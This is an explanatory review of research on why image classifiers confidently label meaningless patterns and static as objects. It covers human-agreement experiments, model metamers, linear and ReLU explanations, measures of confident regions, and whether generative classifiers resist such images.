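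Another experiment tested whether people and networks agree on what some objects look like, even if they differ on others. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several patterns for each label. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five patterns for a label looked most and least like the object, then tested both sets on new people. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the patterns chosen as most like the object and significantly below chance for those chosen as least like it, though the network was equally confident about both. In a reply to reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues gave the example of "tile roof", where agreement was 75% for one pattern and about 17% for another.

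Agreement below chance means that people did see something in those patterns, but it suggested a different label. It also means that an image doesn't have to look like the object for the network's confidence to be high. The search sometimes produces a visible resemblance, but confidence is just as high when it doesn't.

People agreed with the network even less often on images evolved to fool a digit classifier. Choosing from ten digits, they picked the network's label 13.5% of the time for CPPN patterns and 10.4% for static, where chance was 10%. Agreement on the patterns was slightly above chance partly because people tended to answer "0" or "1". In the same experiment, agreement averaged 26% for images evolved against networks trained on photographs, also with ten labels.

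### Patterns that fool ten networks

A pattern that fools only one network may depend on a quirk of that network, which people can't reasonably be expected to see. Zhou and Firestone had suggested that people would do better on images that fool many networks. They called this the "knowable noise" conjecture: if the noise is visible, works on several systems and survives changes such as rotation, and if those systems recognise ordinary images as well as people do, the images will tend to look to people like the objects they are labelled as.

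Dujmović and colleagues searched 10,000 evolved patterns for ones that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence, and used 20 of those. When people chose between the networks' label and random alternatives, they again did much better than chance, which fits the conjecture. When the alternatives shared the pattern's visible features, they did slightly worse than chance. Any two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time, less often than people agreed with each other.

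The experiment's design makes the below-chance result less surprising. The researchers had asked 20 people to suggest labels for each pattern and used their favourites as the alternatives to the network's label. They had also left out patterns that plainly depicted the object. But the experiment does show that ten networks can agree on a label that people would not have thought of. The earlier evidence that CPPN patterns transfer between networks therefore doesn't show that people would use the same cue.

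### Static that nobody could match

People failed most clearly on newly generated static. Dujmović and colleagues gave every pixel a random value, then adjusted the pixels along the gradient until AlexNet or a newer network, ResNet-18, was more than 99% confident in a chosen label. They showed 200 people three of these images at a time, with photographs of the target object, and asked which image contained it. People scored at chance for both networks, and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

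This differs from the result for the eight older pieces of static, which people matched 29% of the time when chance was 12.5%. The difference may be due to how the images were made. In an evolutionary search, a change may have to be fairly large to be useful, whereas following the gradient can combine thousands of tiny changes into a large change in a logit. If so, the part of a gradient-made image that produces the label may be a very faint adjustment to ordinary noise.

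### Firestone's reply and the question of eyesight

Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for *eLife*, which published the reviews with the authors' replies. One reviewer, evidently Firestone, argued that Zhou and Firestone's original conclusion was modest and had survived the reanalysis. They had set out to refute the claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and even the mean agreement was above chance in all their experiments. Nguyen had written to them that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

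The reviewer compared the dispute to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most lose only a pound. The share of people who beat chance can be used to test the same kind of claim. The reviewer added that the blindfold calculation makes the 88% more impressive, because the baseline was 45%, not the 50% readers would have assumed.

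Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had only said it was *possible* to make images that people can't recognise, which is still true. They also pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had made stronger claims, such as that there was "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices", and had denied that superficial features were responsible.

Both sides have a point because they answer different questions. The patterns contain something that helps people guess the network's labels. But an explanation should let a person predict those labels, so how often people agree with the network matters more than whether they agree at all. People in these experiments had no explanation of how the network works, so their scores are a baseline. An explanation of the static would have to raise people's accuracy well above 29% on the older images, or above chance on the newer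 ones.

Zhou and Firestone also suggested why a network's behaviour might seem stranger than it is. People distinguish between what something looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels cannot express this difference. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, so "bagel" may be a sensible answer.

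This accounts for the choice of label better than for the confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's choices could also produce high confidence if one treated them as votes and applied softmax, but the result depends on how the votes are scaled. If 110 people vote for "bagel" and 90 for "pretzel", softmax on the raw votes gives "bagel" a confidence of almost exactly 100%. If the same votes go in as proportions, 0.55 and 0.45, it gives about 52%. Nothing about the people determines which scale is right. A network's scale comes from its weights, so an explanation of its confidence still has to show how those weights turn a weak resemblance into such a large gap between logits.

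The reviewer had a different concern about the new static. They accepted that people were at chance on it and called it the most interesting experiment in the paper, but thought the limits of human eyesight might be responsible. Zhou and Firestone had made this argument in 2019 about a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after tiny changes to its pixels. A network receives the exact pixel values, while a person sees the picture on a monitor, through an eye with limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. Some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel on the screen. People may therefore miss the changes because they can't see them, which would reveal little about how people recognise objects.

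An earlier study, which both sides cite, provides some evidence for this view. Researchers put a model of the retina in front of a network and then generated perturbations to photographs. People who saw the perturbed photographs for about 70 milliseconds were slightly more likely to make the network's mistake. Dujmović and colleagues point out that human accuracy fell by less than 10%.

They gave two reasons for thinking that eyesight is not the main explanation. First, the same algorithm produces some images that people can match and others that they can't, and the network is unlikely to rely on invisible details only in the second group. Second, networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an odd angle, changes that anyone can see.

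Neither reason shows whether eyesight is the problem with the new static. The first applies to the CPPN patterns, which consist of bold shapes, and the reviewer agreed that eyesight could not explain those. The second applies to pictures of real objects. A direct test would subtract the starting noise from the finished static, amplify the difference, and show people the result. If they could then match it to the label, the problem was their eyesight. The SPOOF images made by Gupta and colleagues would also be useful, because most of the coloured dots in them should be visible. If people can't match those images either, eyesight is a poor explanation.

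### Images that match a photograph inside the network

Guessing experiments compare people's guesses with the network's final answer, so they can't show where in the network the difference arises. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the stages of a network one at a time in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

In the study of vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same. Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still appear as the same yellow, because they have the same effect on the eye. A model metamer is the equivalent for a neural network: an image synthesised to produce the same activations as a given natural image at one stage. Feather and colleagues made them as follows:

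1. Run a photograph through the network and record its activations, $A$, at the chosen stage.
2. Run an image of white noise through the network and record its activations, $A'$, at the same stage.
3. Adjust the pixels of the noise by gradient descent to reduce the difference, $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$.
4. Accept the result only if the activations match far better than those of two unrelated photographs, and if the network gives the metamer the same label as the original.

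In these networks, each stage receives only the previous stage's output. If two images produce the same activations at one stage, they also produce the same activations at every later stage, so the network gives them the same label with the same confidence.

Metamers reveal a network's invariances, which are the changes to an image that leave the network's activations the same. A good classifier needs some invariances, because a lion is still a lion if it moves to the left of the picture. Researchers speak of excessive invariance when a network also doesn't respond to changes that, for people, turn the lion into something else or into nothing recognisable. The same network can also have the opposite fault, which is to respond to changes that people ignore. Adversarial perturbations reveal this second fault.

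Groups of about 20 people looked at photographs and metamers. Each image was followed by a mask of noise, and then people clicked on one of 16 icons to identify what the image had shown. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Feather and colleagues tested ten networks this way, including AlexNet, ResNet-50, two versions of CLIP and a large vision transformer.

People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks labelled the metamers as accurately as they did the photographs. People's wrong answers for the late-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern. They apparently saw no particular object in these images, unlike in the CPPN patterns that they consistently took for something else.

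A late-stage metamer of a lion is therefore static that the network classifies exactly as it does a photograph of a lion. If the network labels the photograph with high confidence, the metamer is also a fooling image. From the matched stage onwards, the static gets the label "lion" for the same reason that the photograph does. A full explanation must also show how the earlier stages turn static into the activations that the photograph produces.

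Ordinary fooling images could work differently, because the search that produces them rewards only the network's confidence. The activations inside the network may therefore be unlike those of any photograph. Feather and colleagues did not trace such images through the network's stages, so we can't assume that they diverge from human vision at the same stage as the images in that study.

The early stages succeed because they discard very little, so an image has to look like the photograph to match it. Feather and colleagues note that a model that copied its input would pass the test perfectly. The test shows the point by which a network has discarded the information that people need, and for most of the networks this happened gradually over several stages.

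### What changed training does to metamers

Feather and colleagues found that late-stage metamers were about as hard to recognise when they came from networks trained without labels, which had learned to respond similarly to different crops of the same photograph. The difficulty therefore does not arise only because a network that has to tell 1,000 labels apart can ignore everything else. Training on pictures with altered textures, which reduces networks' tendency to rely on texture more than shape, did not make the metamers any easier to recognise either.

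Adversarial training made the networks' metamers clearly more recognisable to people, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than photographs for every network in the study. The test was also easy, because people can often pick the right one of 16 categories from a badly distorted picture.

The evidence is mixed on whether a network that is harder to fool also responds to images more as people do. Among 25 networks with adversarial training, those that resisted perturbations better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One blurs its activations slightly before shrinking them, and the other has a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. Both resisted perturbations and fooling images better than the ordinary AlexNet,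 and to a similar degree, but people found the metamers of the version that blurs much easier to recognise, especially at the middle stages.

### How much is peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally could not recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 either. Across all the networks and stages, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks did, with a correlation of at least 0.86 both for images and in parallel experiments on speech.

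Much of the mismatch between a network and people is therefore also a mismatch between that network and other networks. Each network seems to ignore some differences between images that its task doesn't require it to ignore. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these network-specific invariances.

People might have private invariances too, which would make the networks less unusual than they seem. This is hard to test because nobody can read out a person's activations and run gradient descent on them. *MAME* (2025) proposes a way to explore metamers using feedback from human observers instead. Feather and colleagues argue that the networks' private invariances are at least avoidable, since changes in training and design reduced them.

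If each network has its own quirks, an image that has to match a photograph inside several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching networks every ten steps of the synthesis. Metamers from late network stages (about 80% of the way through) remained recognisable when made with four convolutional networks, but not when made with four ordinary vision transformers. Lukas and colleagues judged recognisability with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so people might see the images differently.

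This seems to conflict with the result for the patterns that fooled ten networks, where agreement between networks did not help people at all, but the two tasks are very different. A pattern can fool ten networks if it contains a few cues that all of them associate with the label, so agreement on a label is apparently too weak a condition to make an image look like anything to people. A joint metamer has to reproduce the activations of one particular photograph in every network, which leaves far less freedom.

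### Photographs that dissolve while the label stays

Borji's July 2026 study, which turned photographs into coloured noise without changing the network's label, includes a small test of how much a network's labels can differ from what people see. The search keeps each altered photograph at least a set distance from the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. At a distance of 16, the change is about as large as the picture itself.

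Five people labelled small photographs from ten categories and could answer "cannot tell". For comparison, Borji also added random noise of the same size to the photographs.

| Distance from the photograph | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Borji's images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People, Borji's images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

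The gap in the last column is very large, but it comes from few answers. The 8% is one correct answer out of 12. People mostly chose "cannot tell" at the largest distances, so they knew they could not see the object.

People lost the object about as quickly under random noise as under the changes made by the search, so their failure needs no special explanation. The network could be recognising the object from traces of the photograph under the noise, from a pattern that the search added, or from both. Adding the same changes to a blank image would help to show which.

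A second network, not used in the search, still labelled 48.5% of the most heavily altered images correctly, compared with about 15% of those with random noise. The altered images therefore still contained some information about the object that another network could use, though people got almost nothing from it. With larger photographs from ImageNet, a second network kept the label only about 10% of the time at a moderate distance, and even less often at larger distances. Nearly all the information that sustained the label in those images was specific to the original network, much as it was in the late-stage metamers.

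Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but larger tests are practical. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports 116,715 answers from 246 people, who identified digits in images synthesised near the boundaries between a network's labels. These figures exclude another 154 people who failed attention checks. The images were ambiguous digits rather than meaningless patterns, but the method records how people's answers spread over all ten digits. That spread would be a much better comparison with a network's confidence than a count of correct guesses.

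### Which images have a visible reason

A few patterns, such as the chainlink fence, look enough like the object that people give them the same label as the network. For these patterns, the visible resemblance almost fully explains the network's label. They barely count as fooling images, since people recognise something in them.

In many other CPPN patterns, people can see only part of the reason for the network's label. They can use the orange curve to rule out most labels, leaving ones such as "volcano" and "table lamp", but they can't tell from it which label the network will choose or why its confidence is above 99%. The guessing experiments also don't prove that the network uses the curve. A person might guess "volcano" from the colour while the network responds to something else. To check this, researchers would have to remove the curve and measure the logits, much as Nguyen and colleagues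 removed repeated motifs and measured confidence.

People have found no visible reason for the network's response in static made by following the gradient, in static evolved to fool digit classifiers, or in most late-stage metamers of ordinary networks. Better eyesight might help with the static made by following the gradient. For the metamers, much of the reason seems to lie in what one particular network ignores, which looking harder at the image would not reveal.

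It is less clear whether people can see what the network responds to in the "lion" static. Nguyen and colleagues evolved it pixel by pixel, like the eight images that people matched better than chance. But those people had photographs of the object to compare and only eight images to choose from, and they were still wrong about 71% of the time.

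## Confident regions far from any real image

When people see no lion in the static, the explanation may lie more in how a classifier handles images that aren't photographs than in that particular picture. Nguyen and colleagues proposed such an explanation. AlexNet and the other networks they fooled are discriminative models, which learn the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$, but not how likely the image is. AlexNet gives an output for every possible image of its input size, a number with more than 370,000 digits. Its training photographs constrain its outputs for only a tiny fraction of these images, and it divides the rest among its labels as a side effect.

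Each label may therefore cover far more of this space than its real images do. A picture could be very different from every photograph of a lion and still lie deep inside the "lion" region, where the boundaries with other labels are far away and confidence is high. Similarly, a classifier that told cats from elephants only by their weight would be more confident that a cargo ship was an elephant than that a real elephant was one.

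Nguyen and colleagues also predicted that fooling images should have a very low probability under a generative model. Such a model learns which images are likely, so it provides $p(x)$ as well as $p(y \mid x)$, and a system could discount a confident label when $p(x)$ was too low. They could not test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet scale to images like ImageNet's.

### Many small changes, one large sum

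A network could in principle have low confidence everywhere outside its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is not what happens, because networks consist mostly of linear parts, which are weighted sums of their inputs. If $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ the image and $\eta$ a change to the image, then

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

so the change adds $w \cdot \eta$ to the output. If every pixel may move by the same small amount, the largest increase comes from raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. With $n$ pixels, weights of average size $m$ and changes of size $\epsilon$, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$.

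Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, each weight has size 0.01, and every pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that raises the output. Each pixel adds 0.001 to the output, so together they add 10. If the output is one label's logit and it started equal to 999 others, the network's confidence in that label is now about 96%.

The direction of the changes matters much more than their size. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving a total of typically about 0.1, a hundred times smaller. A person would probably see the same faint static in both cases. Fewer, larger changes can also add 10, for example if 1,000 pixels each moved by the full 1.0. The SPOOF search of Gupta and colleagues does something similar with its scattered dots.

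Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness in a classifier with no hidden layers, so the weakness doesn't depend on depth. This classifier assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 59.8% of their noise samples. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives high confidence only to inputs close to particular stored points, did so for none of them.

They also made fooling images for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, by starting from noise and taking a single gradient step towards a chosen label. The network then gave that label a confidence of at least 50% about three quarters of the time. This success rate ranged from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the elaborate patterns in Nguyen and colleagues' images came from the search method used to generate them, and that a network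 can be fooled without such patterns.

The noise values, however, followed a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the pixels of the digit images run from 0 to 1. About two thirds of the noise values therefore fell outside the pixel range. These inputs were far from the training data, but they could not be displayed as images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation. If that explanation were exactly right, a photograph and its perturbed version would lie in a single region of the input space where the network behaves as one linear function. In practice, the path between them crosses many such regions, more than a path in a random direction does. A weaker form of the sum above can still hold, because a logit can keep rising while its slope changes many times. The objection also concerns perturbed photographs, and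 the slopes could behave differently around static.

### Along a ray from the origin

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the idea as a theorem for networks that, like AlexNet, replace negative sums with zero, an operation known as ReLU. For almost any input $x$, the network's confidence in one of its labels approaches 100% as all the input's values are multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$.

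The proof is short:

1. Each unit in a ReLU network is either passing its sum on or outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The possible combinations of switches cut the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions.
2. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back to it later.
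3. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
4. In that last region, the logit for label $k$ is $\alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other label by a gap that grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

As that gap grows, the confidence in the leading label approaches 100%. If there are ten labels and one logit leads each of the others by $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is about 15% at $\alpha = 1$, 94% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.96% at $\alpha = 20$. The only exceptions are inputs for which two labels tie exactly, and networks in which two labels have identical weights in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider the second case hardly imaginable after normal training.

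The theorem does not by itself explain fooling images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pixel values are bounded, so multiplying an image by 20 gives numbers that no picture can contain. The ray soon leaves the box of valid images, and the theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence inside that box.

They therefore also ran experiments on networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, and a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The noise in the second and third rows of the table is smoothed and lies in the valid range. For the third row, a gradient search could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The last two rows start from plain random noise.

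| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, real test images | 99.1% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 75.1% |
| Mean confidence, noise | 46.3% | 72.0% | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Mean confidence, noise after the search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median $\alpha$ needed for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Multiplied noise above 95% after clipping to the valid range | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

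The last row appears to show that the theorem applies inside the box, but clipping changes the pictures a great deal. If $\alpha$ is 8.1, clipping sets every value above about 0.12 to the maximum, so roughly 88% of the values become identical. The clipped pictures are mostly white with dark specks. They are valid fooling images, but they no longer lie on the ray that the theorem describes.

The third row is better evidence because it is much closer to the case of the "lion" static than anything that happens at infinity. The network labels ordinary noise with only moderate confidence, but nearly every noise image has another close to it that the network labels with near certainty.

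The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, which multiply activations together as well as adding them. Gupta and colleagues fooled one easily, so ReLU's straight lines can't be the whole reason fooling images exist.

Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for RBF networks, where every logit is a sum of terms that shrink to zero as the image moves away from the training examples. Far from all of them, the logits are nearly equal, and each of $K$ labels gets a confidence of about $1/K$. High confidence far from the data is therefore due to certain network designs, not to classification in general. Goodfellow and colleagues point out, however, that RBF units respond only to close matches, so they generalise poorly, and that the deeper versions that resisted perturbations could not fit even the training images well.

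### A "cat" with 3,060 dimensions

A more recent paper tries to measure the confident regions directly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all valid images that the network assigns to it above a chosen confidence $p_0$:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D \mid p(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

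Here $D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. To draw a sample from the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the log-confidence in "cat", clipping pixels that leave the valid range, until the confidence passes 90%. They used up to a million of these fooling images for each estimate.

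They then ask in how many directions the samples vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio, which they calculate from the variances $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 3,072 if all 3,072 variances are equal, and 10 if ten are equal and the rest are zero. A direction with little variance adds little to the ratio.

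For an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of test photographs correctly, the participation ratio was about 3,060 for every class, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that there are exponentially many images that a network confidently labels as a cat but a person does not. They call this exponential misalignment.

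CLIP, which scores how well pictures match captions, gave similar results. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues included a caption of random letters. The images for this caption and those for "a photo of a bedroom" each varied in more than 135,000 dimensions and looked like noise. The threshold for including an image in a caption's set was a similarity of 0.6, about twice what a real photograph scores with a matching caption, so a typical photograph of a bedroom would not belong to CLIP's "bedroom" set.

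### How dimension could make networks easy to fool

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to connect dimension with vulnerability. They replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ directions and has a random centre. Its average squared distance from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

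where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a squared average of $1/6$, and nothing can reduce that difference in these directions. The second term covers the other $d$ directions, in which the image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre and the ellipsoid extends about $R$ of the way.

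Two random CIFAR-sized images have an average squared distance of $3072/6 = 512$. In a simulation with large ellipsoids, the squared distance fell from about 500 when the ellipsoids had few dimensions to about 50 when they filled every dimension. A high-dimensional "cat" set would therefore pass close to every image, including photographs of dogs, which would explain both fooling images and adversarial perturbations.

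This led to the predictions that networks that resist perturbations should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and that those manifolds should lie further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, which ranged from no resistance to a robust accuracy above 70%, meaning that a set of strong attacks failed on that share of photographs. Both predictions held. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. The squared distance from random images rose from near zero for the least robust networks to about 600 for the most robust. Distances from real photographs followed the same trend.

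For a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the samples from every class still looked like noise. For one with 71%, some samples were recognisably horses, dogs or deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140. However, even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of real photographs barely better than chance.

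### What the participation ratio measures

These numbers support the argument less than they appear to, because the strict dimension of a perceptual manifold can't differ between networks. A network's confidence changes continuously as pixels change, so if it is 95% for one image, it stays above 90% for every image close enough to it. The set of images above 90% confidence therefore has all 3,072 dimensions if it contains any image at all. A person's "cat" set is full-dimensional too, because someone who accepts a photograph as a cat will still accept it after a tiny change to any pixel.

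The comparison has to be about how widely the sets spread, because having every dimension doesn't bring a set close to anything unless the set is also large. In the toy model, if an ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 0.1, the formula gives a squared distance of about 507, almost the same as between two random images.

The sampling method is also a problem. Each sample begins as noise whose pixels vary independently, so the participation ratio is already at its maximum before the search starts. $N$ samples of pure noise give an estimate of about $D/(1 + D/N)$, which is 3,063 for a million CIFAR-sized images. The ordinary network's figure of 3,060 is almost the same, mostly because the search barely had to alter the noise.

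This also weakens one of the two tests, because the method partly links distance to the participation ratio. If the search hardly moves the noise, the finished samples stay close to their starting points and still vary in every direction. Moving them a long way towards a common pattern raises the distance and lowers the participation ratio. The gibberish caption fits this reading, since a search that barely changes its starting noise will give much the same participation ratio whatever the target is.

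The 90% confidence threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often give real photographs more than 95%, while robust ones give 60% to 70% to photographs that they label correctly. An image therefore has to be unusually cat-like to reach 90% on a robust network, but not on an ordinary one. Salvatore and colleagues also had to leave out two combinations of network and class because the search never reached the threshold for them.

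The figure for people is based on photographs, but people also recognise cats in drawings, odd colours and grainy pictures. Tolerance for grain can't close the gap between tens and thousands. If noise added to the photographs contributed as much variance as the photographs themselves, the participation ratio would rise only from 10 to about 40. However, nobody has sampled the full range of pictures that people accept.

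The remaining claim is that images an ordinary network confidently calls a cat lie close to almost any noise image. A search can start from the noise and reach such an image by making small changes, while people see only noise throughout. The results of Hein and colleagues support this claim, and the distances that Salvatore and colleagues measured are good evidence for it whatever the participation ratio means.

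However, a region can be close to every noise image and still have a tiny volume, which has no equivalent in two or three dimensions. In the example with 10,000 pixels, changes of about 0.1 per pixel can raise the "lion" logit of any noise image by 10. But for unaltered noise between 0 and 1, the logit has a standard deviation of only about 0.29, so a logit 10 above the average is some 35 standard deviations out, and random sampling would never find one. Nguyen and colleagues' picture of huge territories may be right for a few labels, such as "frog", which the network gave to about half of Goodfellow and colleagues' noise images. For "aeroplane", which it gave to none of them, a thin region that passes close to every noise image fits better.

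### Measuring the regions with random slices

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided some of these problems by starting with a photograph from one class instead of noise. They chose $d$ random directions in the space of images and searched for another class using only combinations of those directions. This is like having $d$ dials, each of which adds or subtracts one fixed pattern of static.

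The method relies on the fact that two flat shapes usually intersect only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, a line usually meets a plane ($1 + 2 = 3$), but two lines usually miss each other ($1 + 1 < 3$). If random $d$-dimensional slices of a $D$-dimensional space are just large enough to meet a region reliably, the region behaves as if it had $D - d$ dimensions. The result depends on how wide the region looks from the starting point, so a tiny full-dimensional region wouldn't count as large.

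For a standard CIFAR-10 network and a confidence threshold of 50%, the estimate exceeded 3,000 out of 3,072 for all ten classes, so fewer than 72 random dials were enough to reach any class. Fort and colleagues did not restrict the regions to valid pixel values, so some of the images may lie outside the box, as in the theorem about rays. The result still supports the claim of closeness, and it does not depend on starting from noise.

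It also gives reason to doubt that high dimension is a defect. Networks trained on more photographs had regions of higher dimension, as did wider networks and those that were more robust to noise and other corruptions. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can't generalise at all, had regions of lower dimension. Averaging several networks, however, improved accuracy while reducing the dimension.

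The later study, which Fort and Ganguli also worked on, links lower dimension to better resistance to perturbations. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different measures and resisting random corruption differs from resisting a deliberate search. But they suggest that part of a region's size comes from learning well. A network has to extend the label "cat" from its training photographs to cats it has never seen, and one that extends it widely enough to do this may also apply it to a great deal of static.

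### Would a generative model be harder to fool?

Nguyen and colleagues' prediction depended on $p(x)$ being low for meaningless images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues checked this for several kinds of generative model, including Glow, which can calculate the exact likelihood of an image. The table shows results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, in bits per pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

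| Images | Bits per value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Plain grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

As predicted, the model assigns a far lower likelihood to random noise than to photographs like those it was trained on. But it assigns a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to those photographs, and a higher one still to a plain grey square. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two other types of model, and combining five Glow models didn't fix it.

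They traced much of the effect to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they fall in the middle of the range the model learned. Moving any image's pixels towards grey raised the likelihood that the model assigned to it. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a similar tendency for models to assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data that is simpler than their training data.

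A likelihood filter would therefore probably catch dense static, such as the "lion". It might well let through smooth CPPN patterns, and its response to a few hundred dots on a black background is hard to guess. None of these models was tested against a search that tried to raise both confidence and likelihood, which would be more difficult to withstand.

A generative model can also act as the classifier. It learns how likely an image is under each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and Bayes' rule converts these likelihoods into confidences. This alone doesn't keep the model from being fooled, because Bayes' rule only compares the labels with each other, as softmax does. Suppose a piece of static has a likelihood of $10^{-5000}$ under "lion" and $10^{-5005}$ under each of 999 equally common alternatives. The confidence in "lion" is then about 99%, even though the static is extremely unlikely under every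 label. The system still has to check whether the image is plausible under any label.

Early tests of generative classifiers on perturbed images were discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues found that small perturbations raised one classifier's error rate on digits from 0.88% to 97.5%. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained models that were robust on digits, but the robustness disappeared completely on CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier isn't guaranteed to detect perturbed inputs. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) still concluded that existing density models couldn't reliably give low likelihoods to optimised unfamiliar images. Adding adversarial training made its generative classifier about as robust as the best discriminative ones.

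Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, have since given better results. They learn to remove noise from images. To use one as a classifier, researchers add noise to a picture, have the model remove it once for each label, and choose the label that gives the best reconstruction. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), studies have found that such classifiers resist adversarial perturbations and misleading correlations, and that their errors resemble people's. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also reports clear advantages on photographs that differ from the training data in realistic ways, but says that diffusion classifiers require too much computation to be practical.

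An approach that needs less computation trains a small ordinary classifier on the diffusion model's internal activations. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that this gives some resistance to perturbations, though less than the best adversarial training. Because this classifier is discriminative, the approach doesn't test the original prediction.

All of these successes involve pictures with real content. They make it more plausible that a good generative classifier would be hard to fool with static, but resistance to perturbed photographs doesn't establish it. The prediction has done best on random noise, to which generative models do assign very low probability, and worst on simple images. This is a serious gap because many fooling images are simple.

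### Why fooling images exist, and why this one is a "lion"

The geometric account lets a person predict whether a search will succeed. Anyone who understood the sum over 10,000 pixels would expect a search against an ordinary network to work for most labels, from most starting points, and to need only small changes if it can coordinate them. These expectations have held up well. But the account doesn't help a person sort new pieces of static by whether the network will label them lions or robins, which the prediction test requires.

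An RBF network, which replaces the linear parts of the classifier, doesn't give confident labels to noise. This is the closest thing to an intervention, but the network also differs in almost every other way, so the result shows only that some difference between the designs matters. Training a network to have low confidence on noise is a more targeted intervention, which the geometric account suggests. The account is therefore useful for designing remedies, but a person still couldn't use it to draw a meaningless image that the network would label "lion".

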